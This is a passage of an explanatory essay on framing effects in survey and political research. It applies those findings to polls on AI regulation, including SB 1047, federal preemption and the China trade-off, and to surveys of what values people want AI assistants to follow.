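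In polls the group commissioned, voters in these districts trusted Democrats over Republicans by 7 to 10 points to hold AI executives accountable. Nationally, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that 64 per cent of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. A Republican who wanted AI regulated therefore had a reason to defect, at least on this question.

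At least three of the four incumbents lost, but so did many other Republicans. Democrats had gained 44 House seats by 12 November, according to Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026). They won 56 per cent of the national House vote to the Republicans' 42, according to an unofficial count in The Green Papers' *2026 General Election 120th U.S. House Popular Vote*. Republicans had won that vote by under 3 points in 2024, so the lead moved about 16 points towards the Democrats. Van Orden had also won by under 3 points in 2024 and lost by more than 6 this time, according to The Badger Project's *Cooke flips western Wisconsin House seat on 3rd attempt* (2026), a shift of only about 9 points.

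Van Orden's district shows no sign of an extra swing, though the comparison is rough because districts don't all move together and he might have done better without the advertisements. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican whom another advertisement had linked to Jeff Bezos and handouts for data centres, kept his seat. In Michigan, Barrett and his challenger argued about the war in Iran as well as data centres, according to *Progressive William Lawrence unseats Tom Barrett in Michigan* (Green, 2026). To measure the effect of the advertisements, Tomorrow Together would have had to choose at random where to show them.

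National surveys after the election differ on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found AI at the bottom of the list of issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the network's exit polls. Both results can be true, since a voter may have several major factors but only one main reason. In *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026), about 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. Data centres can also matter to voters as part of the economy, because many people blame them for higher electricity bills.

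The exit polls contain better evidence on defection. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community voted Democratic, but that alone proves little in an election that Democrats won easily. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and these potentially cross-pressured voters still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some may not have seen any conflict, particularly where Republican candidates had changed their position. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but he lost.

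Many voters could also oppose data centres without leaving their party. Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. Like the Ohio Democrats who voted to ban same-sex marriage in 2004, a Republican there could vote against a data centre and for a Republican candidate on the same day.

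## How far can framing move public opinion?

Framing means presenting an issue or choice in a way that affects how people judge it. A campaign that raises an issue also has to decide how to frame it. For example, opponents of a data centre can talk about electricity bills, while supporters talk about jobs and local taxes.

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of frame. Equivalence frames state the same facts in different words, such as "90 per cent of patients survive this operation" and "10 per cent of patients die". Emphasis frames stress different considerations and are not logically equivalent, as when one leaflet about a data centre deals with bills and another with jobs.

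Only equivalence frames clearly show that people are inconsistent. A patient who would accept the operation under the first description but refuse it under the second has answered the same question differently. A voter who opposes the data centre after reading about bills, but would have supported it after reading about jobs, has responded to different considerations, both of which matter. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, notes that many scholars treated framing effects in general as evidence that citizens are incompetent, although they had not agreed on what a framing effect was.

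### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, assumed that rational choices should at least be consistent. They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths.

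| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that all are saved: 28% |
| Lives lost | 400 die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody dies: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two questions offer the same options. Different people answered each question, so the experiment didn't show that any one person gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 per cent of people (72 minus 22) would have chosen the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

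Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional life adds less to the total than the one before. Suppose, to simplify, that people value a number of lives at its square root. Saving 200 is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so they take the certain programme. When the question is about deaths, losing 400 counts as −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 as −16.3, so they gamble. The wording matters because it encourages people to start from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die".

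The result has held up well. When Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, they again found an effect, though at about 0.6 standard deviations it was roughly half the original. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues reported in 2018 that framing also strongly affected the risks that elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were willing to take. This matters for heresthetic because many of Riker's cases took place in legislatures.

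Researchers still dispute whether the two wordings are equivalent. David Mandel found in 2014 that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the certain programme is better when the question is about lives saved, so choosing it is sensible. The effect vanished when Mandel wrote "exactly 200". Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported that the effect survived such clarifications. If Mandel is right about even some of the participants, the figures no longer show that at least half would have been inconsistent.

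### Forbidding, not allowing and helping the poor

Survey researchers had noticed similar effects much earlier, using split-ballot experiments, in which randomly chosen halves of a sample get different wordings of a question. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked Americans about public speeches against democracy. In one half of the sample, 62 per cent said the country should not allow them, but only 46 per cent of the other half said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Far fewer people wanted a ban by then, but the gap between the two wordings was still large.

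Forbidding something is legally the same as not allowing it, so this looks like an equivalence frame, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Bregje Holleman, who analysed many such experiments around 2000, concluded that the two questions measure the same underlying attitudes but that people translate those attitudes into answers differently. Someone mildly opposed to the speeches may answer no to both "forbid" and "allow". If so, the wording changed how many people appeared to favour a ban without changing anyone's opinion of the speeches.

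The gap is even larger in an experiment on public spending that the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, has included since 1984. In the experiment's first few years, 20 to 25 per cent of people asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 63 to 65 per cent of those asked about "assistance to the poor". A politician could cite either figure as evidence of what the public wants.

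"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are not equivalent wordings, because they bring different programmes to mind. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris showed in 2013 that respondents were about twice as likely to count soup kitchens, homeless shelters and food banks as assistance to the poor as to count them as welfare. Someone who wants more spent on shelters and less on cash benefits can therefore answer the two questions differently without contradiction. The question-wording experiment is good evidence that a label can determine what people think they are judging, but it offers only weak support for the claim that they have no settled views on the subject.

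### A Klan rally on the local news

Emphasis frames are much more common in politics, because rivals usually talk about different facts rather than describe the same fact in different ways. *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) tested them with two local television reports on a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the white supremacist organisation. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. Each participant watched one report and then said how far they would tolerate Klan speeches and rallies. People who had watched the free speech report were more tolerant.

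Nelson and colleagues also tested whether the reports affected tolerance by bringing free speech or public order more readily to mind. They timed people's reactions to words connected with each idea and found no difference between the groups. The groups did differ in how important they thought public order was in this case, and that accounted for the difference in tolerance.

Two real news reports differ in more than emphasis. Viewers of the public order report may have learned that the rally was more dangerous than they had supposed, which is a good reason to be less tolerant of it. The second experiment gave the researchers more control by having participants read articles on a simulated electronic news service, and the results were the same. But readers of an article about safety still learn something about the danger. In a 2015 working paper, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus tried to separate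 emphasis from information and concluded that information did more to change opinions.

### Who is speaking, and who answers?

Participants in the Klan experiments heard one side from a source they had no special reason to distrust. In another 2001 study, *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman varied the source. He attributed the same statements about aid to the poor to either Colin Powell, the widely respected retired general, or Jerry Springer, the host of a television show famous for brawling guests. In a second experiment, an article about a Klan rally appeared to come from either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. The frames changed opinions when they came from Powell or the *Times*, but not when they came from Springer or the *Enquirer*.

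Political arguments also usually have at least two sides. In a 2004 study, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a rally. Support was 85 per cent when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, and 45 per cent when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. But when people heard both considerations, they tended to choose the side that matched their own general principles.

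An example with salience weights shows why that could happen. Suppose two voters both score the rally +5 for free speech and −5 for safety. Voter 1 gives free speech a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, and Voter 2 does the opposite. Each voter's overall judgement is the weighted average of the two scores. A message about free speech moves 0.2 of the weight from safety to free speech, and a message about violence moves 0.2 the other way.

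| Message | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1, allow | −1, ban |
| Free speech only | +3, allow | +1, allow |
| Violence only | −1, ban | −3, ban |
| Both | +1, allow | −1, ban |

Either message alone makes the two voters agree. When they hear both, the messages cancel out, and each voter goes back to the judgement they would have made on their own.

Opposing messages cancel out only if they are about equally strong. Dennis Chong and Druckman tested this in 2007 with arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth, whose strength other participants had already rated. The strong arguments were preserving open space, in favour of the proposal, and its economic cost, against it. Weaker ones included the claim that ordinary voters lacked the competence to decide such a matter. Strong opposing arguments largely offset each other. Repeating a weak argument did not make it as effective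 as a strong one, and using a weak argument against a strong one could move people further towards the other side.

This is a more realistic test than a single news report, but a politician can't use it to predict which argument will be strong. Chong and Druckman called an argument strong if people in a preliminary test found it persuasive, so its later success is not very surprising. Competition protects people from hearing only one side, but the sounder argument may still lose if it is less persuasive.

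Competition also weakens equivalence frames. In a 2004 study, Druckman showed some participants both wordings of a problem and had others discuss it with people who had read the opposite wording. In many of these conditions, the framing effect shrank or disappeared.

The timing of messages also matters. In a study of the USA PATRIOT Act, an antiterrorism law, Chong and Druckman (2010) presented opposing messages days apart rather than together. The effect of the first message had usually faded by the time the second arrived, so most people gave more weight to the second. People who thought more carefully about the messages kept their initial opinion. A late reply can therefore work well on an inattentive public, but it has less effect on people who made up their minds early.

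### How large are the effects on average?

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. The results vary with what researchers measured and whether participants heard more than one side.

| What the researchers measured | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Political attitudes and emotions, across all contexts | Medium |
| Studies with competing frames | Small |
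| Political behaviour | Negligible |

Psychologists conventionally call an effect of about half a standard deviation medium and one of about a fifth small. A medium effect would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to a position beyond about 69 per cent of people, and a small effect to a position beyond only 58 per cent.

Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but within limits, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars suppose. A small average effect supports the first conclusion more directly than the second, because people may have ignored the message or already heard it rather than resisted a bad argument. Druckman and Leeper pointed out in 2012 that an experiment on a well-known issue may find no effect because the same frame had already changed participants' minds. The experiment would then underestimate the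 effect of framing outside the laboratory.

The gap between attitudes and behaviour matters more for anyone trying to win a vote. People answer a survey with little effort and straight after the message, whereas an election may be weeks away, with many other messages in between. A similar gap appeared in the Kentucky experiment on the state's health insurance exchange.

Later large studies offer little evidence that campaigns can find wordings that reliably persuade people. During the coronavirus pandemic, Charles Dorison and colleagues tested health messages on 15,929 people in 84 countries, describing either what people could gain by taking precautions or what they could lose by not taking them. The messages about losses made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their support for policies or their intention to take precautions. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues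 examined 617 political advertisements that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements persuaded viewers more than others, but none of the common theories of persuasion consistently predicted which ones would. The advertisements differed in more than framing, so this is only indirect evidence about frames, but it suggests that a wording that worked in one campaign is a poor guide to what will work in the next.

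### Does a frame remind people or give them reasons?

John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold a mix of favourable and unfavourable considerations on each issue rather than a finished opinion. When an interviewer asks a question, they average whichever considerations come to mind. Someone may believe both that poor families need help and that some claimants cheat. A question about "assistance to the poor" brings up the first belief, while one about "welfare" brings up the second. On this view, a frame works by changing which beliefs come to mind.

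On the other account, a frame gives people a reason, which they consider before deciding how much it should count. A viewer of the Klan report already knew that rallies can turn violent. The report gave reasons to think that the risk mattered in this case, and the viewer could accept or reject them.

The reaction times in the Klan experiment suggest that frames work by giving people reasons, not just by reminding them of ideas, since the frames changed how important people judged the ideas to be without making either come to mind faster. Druckman's experiments on sources also support this, because a frame influenced people when it was attributed to Colin Powell but not when it was attributed to Jerry Springer, though either source could have reminded them of the same idea. Chong and Druckman's weak arguments also brought considerations to mind, but people gave them little weight or reacted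 against them.

This evidence doesn't refute Zaller's theory. He allowed for people to reject a message before it became one of their considerations, so the finding about distrusted sources doesn't seriously count against him. His theory also better explains why the effects fade. A good reason should still persuade people ten days later, but a thought prompted by a news report may not come to mind again. The two accounts probably describe different people, or the same people at different times. Reminders should matter most when people quickly answer a survey question about something they seldom think about, and reasons should matter most when they care about the issue and have time to weigh it.

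Giving people a new argument doesn't guarantee that their opinions will change. Daniel Hopkins studied the American debate over health care reform in 2009 and 2010, when opponents claimed that the bill would create "death panels" to decide who received treatment. People adopted politicians' language to explain their views, but their support for the reform changed much less. Many had apparently picked up new arguments for an opinion they already held.

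### Can an opponent undo a new dimension?

An emphasis frame can shift attention to a new dimension, as Riker's manipulation of dimensions requires. Magnuson used one when he described the shipment of nerve gas as a question about the Senate's powers. The death penalty is a longer-running example. Americans had argued for decades about whether executions were morally right, a question on which few people change their minds. Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun, in *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), traced how attention moved in the 1990s to the risk of executing innocent people. A supporter of capital punishment can share that concern and still believe that murderers deserve to die. Death sentences fell by more than half between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, but murder rates also fell over that period, so the new argument can't account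 for the whole decline.

A frame of this kind seems to affect only a narrow range of opinions. In a 2017 study, Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo tested frames about terrorism, crime, health care and government spending on roughly 3,300 Americans. The effects were mostly confined to the issue each message addressed, with a little spillover to closely related ones. A politician who wants voters to judge a bill by a new standard therefore has to connect that standard to the bill itself, not just raise general alarm about a related issue.

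The other side can also reply. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on framing and conclude that its effects are powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others. A reply needs a credible speaker and an argument of comparable strength, and it has to come before the decision. Supporters of the nerve gas shipment, for instance, would have had to convince senators before the roll call that the president had respected their powers. Election campaigns usually leave time for a reply, but in a legislature an unexpected argument introduced just before a vote may go unanswered.

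Even a good reply may not restore the old majority. If both messages in the rally example reach both voters, each returns to their own principles, and they end up on opposite sides. This should reassure anyone who worries that citizens believe whatever they heard last, but it can hurt a majority. Suppose the two voters belong to a majority that agrees about taxes, and the losing side has brought up the rally to divide them. The majority's leaders would do better if everyone heard only one message, whichever it was, because the two voters would then still agree. If the leaders reply with the other message, they help their opponents split the majority.

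## Why do polls on AI regulation give opposite answers?

In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. A July poll found Californians in favour by 59 per cent to 20, an August poll found them against by 46 to 28, and a September poll found them in favour by 62 to 25. Few voters follow state bills closely, so much of what respondents knew about SB 1047 came from the poll question.

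State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have made developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It would have let the state sue a developer who neglected precautions and caused a catastrophe. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time.

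### Three descriptions of one bill

The July poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The poll's questions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned the August poll, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the wording. After complaints about earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote the September questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who had criticised the bill. The results are in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

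| Poll | What people read about the bill | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, AI Policy Institute | Safety tests, liability for catastrophic harm, arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| August, Chamber of Commerce | A new agency, heavy fines on small startups, an argument against the bill | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| September, with Dean Ball | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board, lawsuits, arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | 13% |

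The Chamber's respondents read that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that such laws could drive companies and jobs out of California, but nothing about the dangers the bill addressed. The bill was unlikely to cover a small startup because of its $100 million threshold. The Chamber told The American Prospect that it had taken the language from the bill's text on penalties. Wiener called the question a push poll about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign call disguised as a survey, and the Chamber interviewed a sample of 1,005 likely voters, so "leading question" would be fairer.

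The other two questions weren't perfectly balanced either. In July people read that developers would be liable if they caused catastrophic harm and "did not take appropriate precautions", which is hard to object to. Support was no lower in September, though the description was drier and included the objection that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify).

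The July poll also asked about eight parts of the bill separately, which gives some idea of which of the Chamber's additions mattered. The new regulatory agency was the least popular part, but 53 per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. Seventy per cent supported liability for catastrophic harm. An agency and penalties were therefore not enough to turn most people against the bill. The remaining possible explanations are the Chamber's mentions of small startups, bureaucrats and lost jobs, and the absence of any argument in favour. Just before the question on the bill, the Chamber's respondents had also read an estimate that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, more than half the jobs in the state.

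Nobody can say how much each phrase contributed, because these were separate polls and not a split-ballot experiment. They differed in their dates, earlier questions and answer options. The July poll sampled Californians in general, and the other two sampled likely voters. Legislators also amended the bill in August, partly to meet objections from the AI company Anthropic. The AI Policy Institute's polls suggest how much such differences might matter. Support rose from 59 to 65 to 70 per cent between July and late August, although the first and last polls described the bill in the same words. That 11-point rise is considerable, but the Chamber's figure is 31 points below the lowest of the three, so most of that gap must come from the wording.

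Even the friendlier polls found rather soft support. In July, 59 per cent supported the bill, but when the same people were asked how their legislators should vote, only 47 per cent said they should vote for it, and 38 per cent were unsure. In September, support dropped from 62 to 48 per cent when people heard who was on each side. The critics included Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, both Democrats, while the backers included Elon Musk. Support fell by 18 points among Democrats and by 6 among Republicans, which would fit Democrats taking cues from their leaders. But the question also introduced new arguments and asked which side people agreed with more, so the names may not account for the whole drop.

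Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Exactly a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 left out the liability for catastrophic harm and the emergency shutdown requirement, each of which had at least 70 per cent support in the July poll.

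### Federal law, state law or both?

The rival polls also seemed to conflict on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 per cent thought the federal level was best for addressing policies for safe AI, and 25 per cent thought the state level was. In the September poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 per cent wanted only the federal government to act.

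These answers are compatible. A voter may rank a federal law first, a California law second and no law last. That voter would choose a federal law over a California one, but would still prefer a California law to waiting for Congress. If the two samples were alike, at least 17 per cent of voters (51 minus 34) preferred federal action but did not choose to wait for it. The pollster's choice of which two options to compare affects the result, as the chair's choice does in the case of the empty plot, but here the voters' rankings need not form a cycle.

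Later national surveys fit this reading. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 per cent wanted the states to, and a third were unsure. In a Fox News poll that let people give responsibility to more than one body, 51 per cent wanted the federal government to have a great deal of it and 39 per cent wanted the states to (Balara, 2026).

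Polls on blocking state AI laws contradicted each other more sharply. In November 2025, TechNet (2025), a trade association for technology companies, found that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred a national approach over "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The reported answers add up to 100 per cent, so respondents evidently had no "not sure" option. In the same week, *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found 34 per cent in favour of a single national standard and 53 per cent against.

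These polls also offered different alternatives. Demand Progress offered a minimum federal standard to which states could add, whereas TechNet's alternative had no federal standard. A public that liked a federal minimum best, a single national standard second and state laws alone least would have given both answers. On this evidence, the federal minimum that Trahan proposed for the FRONTIER Act in November 2026 could be the Condorcet winner, though neither poll compared it with state laws alone. Demand Progress's result is also weaker evidence because only 1,529 of its 2,257 respondents answered that question, and the Democrats among them had already read several times that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill to block state laws.

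Polls on simply blocking state laws agreed more closely. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* used a one-sentence question with no arguments in June 2025. The institute's *Poll* that November asked about adding such a block to a military spending bill.

| Question | For blocking state laws | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Block them for ten years (Institute for Family Studies, June 2025) | 18% | 55% |
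| Block them in a military spending bill (Institute for Family Studies, November 2025) | 19% | 57% |
| Should states be allowed to make AI laws? (Demand Progress) | 35% | 52% |
| Block them in the defence bill, with each party's arguments (Demand Progress) | 30% | 48% |

Opposition stayed between 48 and 57 per cent, but support almost doubled when people had to choose which of two statements was closer to their view. Many who had been unsure apparently leaned towards the block.

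A poll can easily make the opposition look larger by combining the disputed opinion with one that almost everyone shares. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of voters opposed putting the ten-year moratorium into the budget bill. In the same poll, 81 per cent agreed with a single statement that AI is exciting but brings risks and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

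The organisations that paid for these polls all got the answer they wanted. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies had criticised the moratorium, and TechNet's members stood to gain from uniform rules. The pattern continued in July 2026, when GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported 75 per cent support for a Massachusetts bill in a poll sponsored by Anthropic, which has long favoured stronger oversight than many of its competitors. Sponsors can choose the wording and withhold results that don't suit them, so published polls may mislead as a group even if each question is defensible.

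### Would Americans risk losing to China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. In September, a Politico poll found Americans divided on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. In *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, Goddard (2026) reports that 63 per cent of the same respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

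Both polls mentioned the drawback, but one attached it to stricter rules and the other to slowing down. Someone can favour stricter rules while doubting that they would slow anyone down much, but that doubt doesn't apply when the question is about slowing down itself. The answers may also differ because the polls were five months apart, and because one asked what people preferred and the other what they found acceptable. Change Research had found in 2025 that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead, so neither result shows that people are indifferent to China.

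Other pollsters avoid the trade-off by asking about each aim separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Separate questions give a good idea of people's priorities, but they can't show how much of one aim people would give up for the other.

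TechNet took the link with China for granted in its question. It told people that state legislatures had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, then asked how concerned they were that this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat adversaries like China. Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned. Yet the Annenberg survey found that only 5 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China, while 43 per cent expected a negative one and 30 per cent were unsure. Some of the 43 per cent may have meant that the rivalry would become more dangerous, not that America would lose it. Still, most of the public evidently doesn't start from the view that AI will help the country compete.

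### What do experiments with random wording show?

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into groups. Some read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland consumes. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

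The two messages left people with opposite views, on average, of AI's effect on the environment. The control group's average rating was about 9, compared with about 29 after the favourable message and about −21 after the unfavourable one. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less, from 42 without a message to about 37 after the favourable one and 47 after the unfavourable one. The drop to 37 could have been due to chance. All three groups still favoured stricter rules on average, so Brodeur and colleagues overstate their results when they call attitudes to policy highly sensitive to framing. The effect was larger on a policy closely related to the message. The text about buildings raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points.

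The message had about the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. This is consistent with Druckman's finding about Colin Powell and Jerry Springer, since people had no strong reason to distrust either the scientist or the journalist.

Many critics worry about a subtler kind of wording, which describes AI systems as if they were people. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants seven or eight pages about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots. Some participants read that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers asked about the risk of losing control of AI, its effect on jobs, who is responsible for harm, whether safety tests work and whether AI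 is good for society. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings on every outcome but one, where it was inconclusive.

A further 97 of the 815 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, though their views on responsibility and on jobs overall hardly changed. No comparison group read calmer articles on the same subject, but the shift in views of AI's effect on society was large. A text's content seems to matter more than whether it says that a model "thinks", at least after a single reading. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of exposure to such language would have an effect.

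The word "AI" can itself cause confusion. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people who each read a one-sentence definition of AI as a way of finding patterns in data. Afterwards, 21 per cent said their understanding of AI had changed. Some had previously described it as a sentient being. If people start with such different ideas, a pollster who defines the term and one who doesn't are partly asking about different things.

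Answers may also depend on whether people are thinking of themselves or of society. In the environmental experiment, the unfavourable message lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points and on people's own lives and work by about 6. The two smaller effects, on lives and work, disappeared in some versions of the analysis. In a British experiment with 1,041 working-age adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some participants try generative AI. Those participants became more positive about the technology and no more worried about their own jobs, but also more supportive of progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues conclude that concern for society outweighed self-interest. A poll that asks whether AI is good for "you" may therefore be a poor guide to what people want the government to do. To test the wording directly, a pollster would have to ask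 a random half of a sample about "your life" and the other half about "society".

### Which results survive a change of wording?

Americans' overall view of AI is more negative than positive however pollsters ask about it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys, excluding opt-in internet polls. In the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent chose the middle option of feeling both equally. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm and 34 per cent more good. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in the Pew survey and by about three to two in the Quinnipiac poll. Many people who would otherwise answer mildly favourably evidently choose a middle option when they have one, though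 the two questions also differed in other ways.

Rewording doesn't explain the growth in concern either. Pew's 2021 question introduced AI with a short definition, and Pew later changed the wording. But the share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent under the old wording in November 2021 and 38 per cent under the new one in December 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2025). With the question unchanged, it then rose to 52 per cent by the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

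People don't seem to make up their answers on the spot either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their two answers on AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Opinions could still change. In the full surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same period.

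Support for more regulation in general is just as robust. In the second Annenberg survey, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent said too much. Among Republicans the figures were 58 and 9 per cent. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight wordings. The institute wants regulation and chose all eight, so the lower end of that range is more informative than the upper. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland briefed respondents on the main concerns about AI and told them that some experts thought the long-term ones were exaggerated. Its director concluded that the public was wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

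Support for regulation doesn't extend to every way of restraining AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Chamber's poll showed that a particular bill can lack majority support even when people want rules in general.

Two questions in the Demand Progress poll suggest how that can happen. When asked about AI, 68 per cent of voters were more worried that the government would regulate it too little, and 21 per cent that it would regulate too much. When asked about business in general, 44 per cent of the same voters were more worried about too little regulation and 45 per cent about too much. Republicans almost exactly reversed their position: 62 per cent worried about too little regulation of AI and 24 per cent about too much, but for business the figures were 25 and 61 per cent. Opponents of an AI bill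 therefore have good reason to talk about bureaucrats, fines and small companies, because if they can get people to judge the bill as a regulation of business, they don't have to convince anyone that AI is safe.

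## How does wording change what people seem to want from AI systems?

Some AI developers have asked the public what values their systems should follow. Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether an AI assistant should protect users from risky choices and whether it should respect adults' choices, and 60 say yes to each question. At least 20 people must have said yes to both, because 100 people gave 120 yes answers. By publishing only one of the results, the developer could make it look as if the public had given a mandate for a cautious assistant or for a permissive one.

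Suppose 20 people agreed with both, so that 40 want only protection and 40 want only respect for choices. When a user asks for help with a ten-day fast, the assistant can't fully protect the user and fully respect their choice. The 20 people who agreed with both hold the deciding votes, and their answers to the two questions don't show which they would put first. They might also favour protection for the fast and free choice for a risky investment.

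### Principles that hardly anyone opposes

Some people agree with almost any statement put to them, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10 per cent in surveys of people. If 10 of the 60 who endorsed protection would have endorsed anything, only 50 of the 100 answers are evidence of support for it, which is not a majority.

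Pollsters can try to correct for this by reversing some statements, but that has its own problems. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people judged AI answers on political issues by saying how much they agreed with several statements about each answer. The only reversed statement, "This AI response is biased against my view", had the weakest correlation with the others. Earlier research found that reversed questions take more mental effort, so some people may have misread the statement.

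Abstract wording also produces agreement that gives developers little guidance. In late 2023, the researchers who built PRISM, a public dataset on what people want from AI, asked participants to rate the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. The average was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual accuracy and 81 for safety. A developer can't use these averages to decide how an AI should handle a request where the most helpful answer is also a risky one. Another PRISM question asked for principles that the AI would follow "no matter what task you ask it to perform", which invites people to list virtues without exceptions. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the answers averaged 40 words and are best read as what came to mind first.

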